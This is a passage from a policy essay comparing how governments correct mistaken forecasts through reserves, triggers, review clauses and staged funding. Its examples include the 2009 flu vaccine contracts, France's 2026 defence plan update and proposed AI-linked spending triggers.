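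Two assumptions account for almost all of the French excess. Planners expected each person to need two doses, but trials in the autumn showed that one was enough, which halved the number of doses needed. They also planned for 75 per cent of the population to be vaccinated, and only 8.5 per cent were. As a result, the original order contained about 17.5 doses for each person vaccinated. Turnout was probably so low in part because the illness was mild, so severity, which the trigger did not include, affected both the need for vaccine and the demand for it.

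The campaign cost France between €700 million and €760 million, or more than €110 per person vaccinated. The total includes €48.5 million in compensation to the manufacturers, about 13 per cent of the value of the cancelled doses.

### What the Hine review found

Hine judged the British response proportionate and effective overall, and strongly supported contracts signed in advance. The manufacturers' trade group, UVIG, also supported them, arguing in its *H1N1 (Swine flu) Response Review* that they had allowed significant investment and avoided complicated negotiations under intense pressure. The manufacturers had an obvious interest in such contracts, but it is hard to see how Britain could otherwise have secured a place near the front of the queue for vaccine.

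The review was more critical of the terms. British government contracts usually let the state stop deliveries if it pays the supplier's reasonable costs. The vaccine contracts had no such break clause. Baxter accepted one when Britain amended its contract in 2009, but GSK refused. Ministers also decided on quantities without asking behavioural scientists how many people would come forward, although the government had a group of them available.

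Some critics thought the purchase was poor value for money. Hine answered that it was insurance against a severe virus, and that a mild outcome did not make it a mistake. The review also rejected buying less and topping up later, because everyone would have wanted more at once if the virus had turned deadly.

Hine is right about the risk, but the argument supports paying for the right to buy a large number of doses, not placing a firm order for all of them. Other countries had signed contracts that combined the two. The head of Baxter in France confirmed to the French state auditor, the Cour des comptes, that several of the company's contracts reserved a share of its capacity and set a minimum order when a pandemic began, with any further doses depending on how severe the pandemic became.

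The auditor found no written evidence that French officials had seriously asked for a way to reduce their order. It blamed their weak position on the huge quantity they wanted. Milon doubted this, because Baxter's small contract with France was just as one-sided, and so were the contracts of countries that ordered much less. A Senate inquiry found only one exception, the Spanish contracts. With so few sellers, a better clause was possible but far from guaranteed.

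### Four questions to ask of a trigger

A drafter should ask who measures the condition, because the measurement may depend on what that person wants. EPA wanted cellulosic fuel to succeed, and the plant owners who supplied much of its information wanted it even more. The court could correct EPA only because refiners were losing money and had the right to sue. The WHO had no stake in the British or French contracts, so its declaration was hard for either side to dispute. But the declaration covered the whole world, and the French auditor concluded that a national plan tied to the WHO's phases could force measures that did not fit conditions at home. France never raised its own plan to phase 6.

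The variable should also track the real need. Fuel output tracked it well, since a refiner can't buy fuel that nobody has made. The spread of a virus tracked it poorly. Its appeal, like that of the EU's compute threshold for AI models, is that officials can measure it before anyone knows how dangerous the virus or model is. Hine recommended triggers more flexible and closer to the evidence than the WHO phases. Where the right variable is slow to measure, a drafter can use the quick one for a small first step and hold the rest of the money until the slow one is known, as Baxter's severity-based contracts did.

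Whether a clause works in both directions depends on which surprise its drafters feared. The American waiver can only lower a target, and no automatic rule would have raised the act's figures if cellulosic fuel had boomed in 2015. The vaccine contracts could only start purchases, and no finding about the virus would have stopped them. By contrast, Hine's review asked for agreed triggers both to open and to close England's flu helpline, which assessed patients and authorised medicines so that doctors were not overwhelmed. The triggers would be based on how much work family doctors could handle.

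The two cases also differ in how a government can get out of its commitment. An American waiver covers a single year, which limits the damage from a bad projection, though a refiner that carried a shortfall from 2010 into 2011 found no fuel in either year. France had no break clause, and the health minister told the Assemblée nationale that it had used the state's general power to cancel 50 million doses on 4 January 2010. The EU's regulator had formally accepted a single dose on 20 November, and that change had looked very likely for more than a month before. The ministry explained the delay partly by the risk of a second wave. The auditor thought France should have cancelled 65 million doses, which would still have left it with 29 million, about five times as many as it used.

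## Reserves, triggers, reviews and staged funding compared

France cancelled its surplus flu vaccine about six weeks after the EU's regulator accepted that one dose was enough. Most governments took much longer to correct a mistaken forecast, and some never did.

| Case | What planners got wrong | Tool available | Used? | Delay until money or rules moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU budget, 2021–2027 | Underestimated AI | Margins, reserves, unanimous revision | The revision went mainly to Ukraine, and the EU paid for AI computing by changing another law | One to two years after ChatGPT for AI factories, three for gigafactories |
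| Pentagon autonomous weapons | Underestimated drones | Reprogramming, reconciliation, annual budget | Reconciliation requested, not passed | Seven months for Replicator, eight so far for the 2026 request |
| British AI computing | Promised machines without a budget | Spending review | Yes | Ten months from cancellation to restoration |
| French defence plan, 2024–2030 | Underestimated threats and drones | Update clause | Yes, before its deadline | 13 months from announcement to law |
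| EU AI Act, compute threshold | Set a line that many models soon crossed | Commission can change it | No | Unchanged after two years |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Overestimated how fast standards would arrive | Ordinary amendment | Yes | Eight months from proposal to law |
| US unmanned vehicles | Overestimated robots | None in the law | No | Congress never corrected the goals |
| Japan's Fifth Generation | Overestimated AI | New plan for each stage, yearly budget talks | For details only | Ran its full term plus a year |
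| US Strategic Computing | Overestimated AI | Managers' discretion | Yes | About four years |
| US cellulosic fuel | Overestimated an industry | Yearly waiver, reset clause | Both | None for the waiver, six years for the reset |
| Pandemic vaccines | Overestimated doses needed | Trigger to buy, no break clause | France used general state powers to cancel | About six weeks |

The delays are only roughly comparable because they start from different events, such as a product launch in one case and a formal proposal in another. The fuel waiver still stands out as the only correction that nobody had to argue for, since EPA had to compare the target with a new projection every year.

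### How large a reserve should be

Inventory theory has a rule for a shopkeeper who must order stock before knowing the demand, and it also works for a budget reserve. Let u be the cost of each euro by which the reserve falls short, and o the cost of each euro that sits idle. Suppose a finance ministry is considering adding one more euro. If the need turns out larger than the reserve, the extra euro saves u. If not, it wastes o. Adding euros is worthwhile until the two expected amounts are equal, which happens when the reserve covers the need with probability

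u / (u + o)

If a missing euro does three times as much harm as an idle one, u is 3 and o is 1, and the reserve should cover the need in 75 per cent of cases. Suppose the need is normally distributed, with an average of 2 per cent of the budget and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Three quarters of a normal distribution lies below the average plus 0.67 standard deviations, so the reserve should be about 2.7 per cent of the budget. With a standard deviation of 4 points, it should be about 4.7 per cent. The average need is the same in both cases, so the extra 2 points are due entirely to greater uncertainty about the need.

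| Cost of a missing euro compared with an idle one | Reserve if the need is 2% ± 1% | Reserve if the need is 2% ± 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 times | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| 9 times | 3.3% | 7.1% |

On the EU's 2027 budget of about €200 billion, the middle row gives €5.3 billion or €9.4 billion. The rule can also be used to work out the cost ratio that a given reserve implies. The EU's tools started the current framework at 2.4 per cent, which would be right for the narrower distribution if a missing euro cost 1.9 times as much as an idle one, and for the wider distribution only if it cost about 1.2 times as much. Anyone who thinks that AI has made needs much less predictable, and that shortages do a lot of harm, should therefore find 2.4 per cent too small.

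The hard part is estimating the inputs. A shortage does less harm if officials can quickly move money from a programme that can spare it, so a government that can reallocate easily needs a smaller reserve. If idle money does more harm than a shortage, the reserve should shrink as uncertainty grows. The spread of needs should widen with time. Farmer and Lafond's formula, with six years of data, gives a typical forecast error about 2.4 times as large at ten years as at three. If the 1-point spread were right for the third year, the reserve for the tenth should be about 3.6 per cent.

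The normal distribution is also a poor description of large shocks. With a standard deviation of 4 points, it gives a 31 per cent chance that the need will be below zero, which makes little sense. Real needs are usually small but occasionally enormous, and no affordable reserve would cover one as large as a war. A reserve is for needs that are too big to absorb but too small to justify reopening the whole budget.

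### Why routine needs drain reserves

The rule assumes that the reserve is still full when the surprise comes. If routine needs have already used 1 percentage point of a reserve worth 2.7 per cent of the budget, the chance that the reserve will cover a surprise falls from 75 per cent to about 37 per cent.

Officials usually spend a reserve on routine needs first because someone is already asking for the money. The people who will need it for an AI surprise in year six don't know it yet, so nobody defends their share. Using the reserve also avoids the objections that managers raise when reallocation takes money from their programme. EU rules let officials spend the general tools on routine needs, and the European Court of Auditors concluded that this "ultimately reduces the amounts available for emergencies".

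France had the same trouble with military operations, which cost more than planned every year. The 2023 defence plan set aside €750 million a year for them from 2025. The 2026 update raised this to €1.45 billion for that year and €1.2 billion a year afterwards. The finance committee of the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, considered the old figure seriously under-budgeted. Before the update, the ministry had covered much of each year's overrun with money meant for other things.

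The remedy is to budget properly for predictable costs and to lock part of the reserve until a later year. The proposed EU budget would do this with some of each country's plan. France builds a general reserve by freezing a share of ministries' money as a precaution. The 2026 update exempts defence from this freeze, which gives the armed forces certainty but leaves the government with less money in reserve if a surprise comes in another area.

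### Paying in steps

Staged funding reduces the cost of a wrong forecast instead of setting money aside for it. Suppose a government can spend 100 on a project that will return 160 if an AI forecast holds and nothing if it fails, and that the odds are even. Committing the whole sum now loses 20 on average:

0.5 × 160 − 100 = −20

Suppose instead that the government spends 20 on a pilot that reveals whether the forecast holds. If it does, the government pays the remaining 80 and bears a delay cost of 10 because the results arrive late. If it does not, the government stops. The average result is a gain of 15:

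0.5 × (160 − 80 − 10) − 20 = 15

Each unit of delay cost reduces the gain by half a unit, because the government bears that cost only half the time. Staging is therefore better than doing nothing only if delay costs less than 40. Above 40, doing nothing is best, although a pilot would still lose less than full commitment until the delay cost reached 80.

| Chance that the forecast holds | Commit 100 now | Pilot first |
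|---|---|---|
| 25% | −60 | −2.5 |
| 50% | −20 | 15 |
| 75% | 20 | 32.5 |
| 90% | 44 | 43 |

The pilot is most valuable when the government is unsure whether the purchase will work. If the government is more than about 89 per cent confident, the harm from delay outweighs the value of the information, so staging a purchase of proven missiles would be a mistake.

The example favours staging by assuming that the pilot always gives the right answer. If the pilot is wrong a fifth of the time, whether the forecast is true or false, the average gain falls from 15 to zero. The Fifth Generation programme had this problem, because its speed target could not show whether the machines would understand language. Its managers also apparently could not stop building special hardware, and a stage loses most of its value when managers cannot change course. Staging needs a pilot that tests the doubtful part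 of the forecast and someone who is free to act on a bad result.

Governments may also cut the pilot short, as the US Army did when it brought forward full development of Future Combat Systems by three years.

The results of AI pilots go out of date. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of task that AI can complete grows almost sixfold in nine months, the longest sprint Britain's RAID taskforce uses. A system that fails in the spring may work by winter, so officials should repeat a failed test before ruling the system out. Fast progress also makes delay expensive if a rival buys sooner. Short pilots with money already approved for the next step keep the delay cost well under the limit, while a pilot that has to wait two years for the next budget may not be worth running.

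### France's review clause

In August 2023, France passed a law that planned €400 billion of defence spending for 2024 to 2030 and required parliament to update the plan by law before the end of 2027 (Sénat, *Projet de loi relatif à la programmation militaire*, 2023). The update had to take account of inflation, the strategic situation and observed technological advances. The proposed EU framework has no comparable clause.

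Some members of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, thought 2027 was too late. Larsonneur, Le Hénanff and colleagues (2023), in *Amendement No DN567*, asked for an update by the end of 2026 because security conditions were changing fast, but withdrew the proposal. Rabault, Bouloux and colleagues, in *Amendement No CF6*, proposed one update by the end of 2026 to cover new threats and technology, and another by the end of 2028 to let the winners of the 2027 elections adjust the plan. Members rejected the amendment.

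On 13 July 2025 the president announced an extra €3.5 billion for 2026 and another €3 billion on top for 2027, according to the Sénat. The update, *LOI no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026), came 13 months later and raised the seven-year total by €36 billion to €436 billion. By then, the 2026 annual budget already contained almost all of the first €3.5 billion, so the review mostly confirmed an increase that was under way.

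The government made the change mainly in response to a strategic review that judged a major war in Europe possible by 2030, and technology was a minor reason. The Sénat's *Actualisation de la LPM 2024-2030* (2026) calculates that at least 40 per cent of the increase, more than €14 billion, will not strengthen the forces' equipment, because it will cover inflation, a new national service, staff and running costs, and replace equipment money that the ministry had already diverted. Drones' share of the plan rose from 1.25 to 1.92 per cent, according to the military website Theatrum Belli's *Guerre des drones*, which summarises a report by senators. That is an increase from about €5 billion to about €8.4 billion.

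AI spending is harder to trace. In March 2024 the armed forces minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said that a new defence AI agency would get around €300 million a year (Research Professional News' *Amiad will house 300 technical and research staff*). At that rate, it would use up the €2 billion that the government had promised for defence AI over seven years, which was about 0.5% of the plan. The 2025 budget provided €300 million, €100 million more than before (Theatrum Belli's *Projet de loi de finances 2025*).

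The total was apparently still €2 billion in April 2026, when *Amendement N° 731 (Rect)* (Cormier-Bouligeon, 2026) proposed reserving €500 million of it for AI that helps commanders plan and decide, with a yearly report to parliament. Cormier-Bouligeon feared that the money would otherwise go to more mature uses, such as predicting repairs. The Assemblée rejected the proposal, which he had prepared with the company Helio Advisory. The yearly report would have been useful, since outsiders can't easily tell what the €2 billion has bought. The earmark was more doubtful, because it would have committed money to one category of AI until 2030 based on what looked important in 2026.

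The updated law sets AI goals for the forces, including AI on all military networks by 2030 and a renewed supercomputer by 2035. These goals are too general for anyone to judge from them in 2028 whether the plan needs changing.

Two smaller provisions deal with uncertainty more directly. The law adds €500 million for research over five years and allows the fields funded to change with technological breakthroughs. But the Sénat's breakdown already assigns about €200 million of this to quantum technology and €200 million to work on tanks. The law also gives the chief of the defence staff €150 million a year to divide among the services, so that units can buy small equipment themselves. Together these provisions come to about €250 million a year, or 0.4 per cent of the 2027 defence budget.

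Reopening the plan also restarted negotiations over its funding. In June 2026 the right wing of the Sénat asked for more money, and the dispute blocked the vote on the budget path, according to Boursorama's *Programmation militaire* (2026). The Sénat's defence committee had wanted another €14 billion. A joint committee of both houses settled the dispute and kept the total at €436 billion, with slightly more in 2028 and slightly less in the two years after. Like the French revision, the EU's 2024 revision gave priority to war and old shortfalls, but it needed the agreement of 27 governments rather than a parliamentary majority.

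The 2026 update left the largest questions open, such as how many frigates and fighter aircraft France needs. A commission will prepare a white paper on them, and the law moved the deadline for setting up the commission from June 2028 to July 2027. The white paper is probably the better time to reconsider AI, because a review can change much more when the design of the forces is also under discussion.

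France has no comparable plan against which parliament can check civilian AI funding. In June 2026 the prime minister promised €655 million for AI. *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA* (Boero, 2026) reports that the budget bill presented on 1 October has no article on AI and does not clearly show the promised sum. The money may be spread across several ministries, but Britain's experience with the Edinburgh supercomputer is a good reason to ask whether it has been budgeted.

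### Triggers tied to AI

The French defence law has several triggers, but none depends on technology. If property sales and other income from outside the budget fall short of the forecast, the next annual budget makes up the difference. If the forces can recruit more people than the year's target, the ministry receives extra money. If the observed price of the forces' fuel rises, the ministry receives extra money during the year, and a lasting rise increases the next budget. If the price falls, the ministry keeps the difference. The fuel price is easy to check, but other ministries bear the cost of this one-sided guarantee.

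Proposals for a similar rule for AI have come from the industry. In April 2026 OpenAI published a set of policy ideas, including what Bloomberg's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) called fast-response safety-net programmes. Under OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, the government would first make sure that unemployment insurance, food aid and Social Security could cope with many more claims. It would then define automatic support, such as cash, training and wage insurance (which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a worse-paid job).

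The proposal is not law. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reported in June that the company had received more than 400 responses and was choosing researchers or projects to fund. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) called many of the ideas politically implausible and said they would become viable only if AI caused severe disruption. This is a serious problem for a trigger in particular, because its advantage is that legislators agree on the rule before the event. If they can agree only afterwards, they are passing an ordinary emergency law.

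Neither the EU's multi-year budget nor the French defence plan releases money according to what AI can do. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 use training compute as a trigger, but for duties on companies rather than funding. Triggers based on unemployment are much older. American unemployment insurance pays for extra weeks when a state's unemployment rate passes a set level, whatever the cause.

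A trigger could be based on AI capability, job losses that officials attribute to AI, or unemployment in general. Capability would give the earliest warning, but it is hard to measure. Suppose a law had released retraining money once a publicly available model reached a time horizon of three hours on METR's test. GPT-5 would have fallen short when it came out, but the same model would have met the threshold later, when METR's new task set raised its score to about 3 hours 32 minutes. A law could name a fixed version of the test, but models soon master fixed tests.

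Counting jobs lost to AI ties the money more closely to the harm, but someone must decide why each job disappeared. A firm that lays off 200 people may have bought AI software, lost a customer and moved work abroad in the same year. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* describes a paper in which Will Raderman and Alex Mechanick argue that Congress should expand existing unemployment and re-employment programmes for all workers, without making them prove that AI took their job. Their approach seems the better starting point. The EU's globalisation fund, which is limited to workers from large restructurings, has gone largely unused, though weak demand may explain some of that.

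The general unemployment rate is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but it rises late and could miss people who never get a first job. A sensible law might tie large payments to the unemployment rate and use AI capability to trigger only small preparatory spending, such as hiring staff and updating claims software, so that an early false alarm would cost little.

### The case against flexibility

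A parliament that approves money without a stated purpose gives up part of its main power over the government. American appropriators made this objection to the Pentagon's request for autonomous weapons, and it is strong when the office asking has little track record. One reply comes from Larsonneur and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that an earlier update would let parliament evaluate the defence plan and decide by law on any change of direction. On this view, a review gives legislators more control than letting a plan run for seven years without one.

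The French experience only partly supports them. The president announced the sums, the government put the first instalment in the annual budget, and parliament debated the plan the following spring without changing the total. Legislators had more influence over the design of flexible funding. The Sénat's defence committee wrote the €150 million for the chief of staff into the plan, and the law requires an evaluation before the arrangement becomes permanent. Parliament controls the amount and who spends it without approving each purchase. The updated law also requires the government to report to parliament by 1 December each year on whether it has applied the plan's financial guarantees.

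Suppliers also object, because a company will not build a factory for orders that may move elsewhere next year. But fixed plans give them less certainty than the totals suggest. French programming laws do not bind the annual budgets, and few of the older ones were carried out as planned, although the 2019–2025 law was until 2023, according to Theatrum Belli's *La nouvelle loi de programmation militaire*. In October 2026 the armed forces minister warned that arms programmes would stall if parliament did not pass a 2027 budget by the end of the year. Defence spending would then stay at its 2026 level, €6.5 billion below plan (Boursorama, *Programmes d'armement "bloqués"*, 2026).

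By the end of 2025, the French ministry had also signed for €117 billion of goods and services that it had not yet paid for, about twice its whole budget for 2026. It had pushed more than €8 billion of bills into the following year. Suppliers were waiting to be paid, and little money was left for new proposals.

A government can give suppliers some certainty without choosing the product years ahead. France now reserves at least 10 per cent of its early-stage defence research money for small and medium-sized firms, whatever they work on. It will also study contracts that pay companies to keep production capacity ready, as European governments did for flu vaccine. Such contracts suit drones better than a five-year order for one model, but the factory has to be able to switch models, and the state pays even if it orders nothing.

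Ministers may still use flexible money for whatever is politically convenient. France's ministry cancelled about €1.72 billion of equipment spending between 2023 and 2025 to help cover running costs that its budgets had left out. New technology is easy to cut because it has few signed contracts and no factory workers to protest.

Rigid budgets are political too, as defenders of flexible ones can point out. EU leaders cut research money in 2024 during a negotiation that needed unanimity, and the larger the change, the more governments can ask for in return. But this does not excuse poor records. The European Court of Auditors found that in some cases the Commission had not properly documented whether it could have moved existing money before asking for more, or how it had calculated the amount. The Court recommended that the Commission define the steps for such decisions and record the options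 it considered. Auditors could then check whether a need was really unforeseen and whether a cheaper source of money was available.
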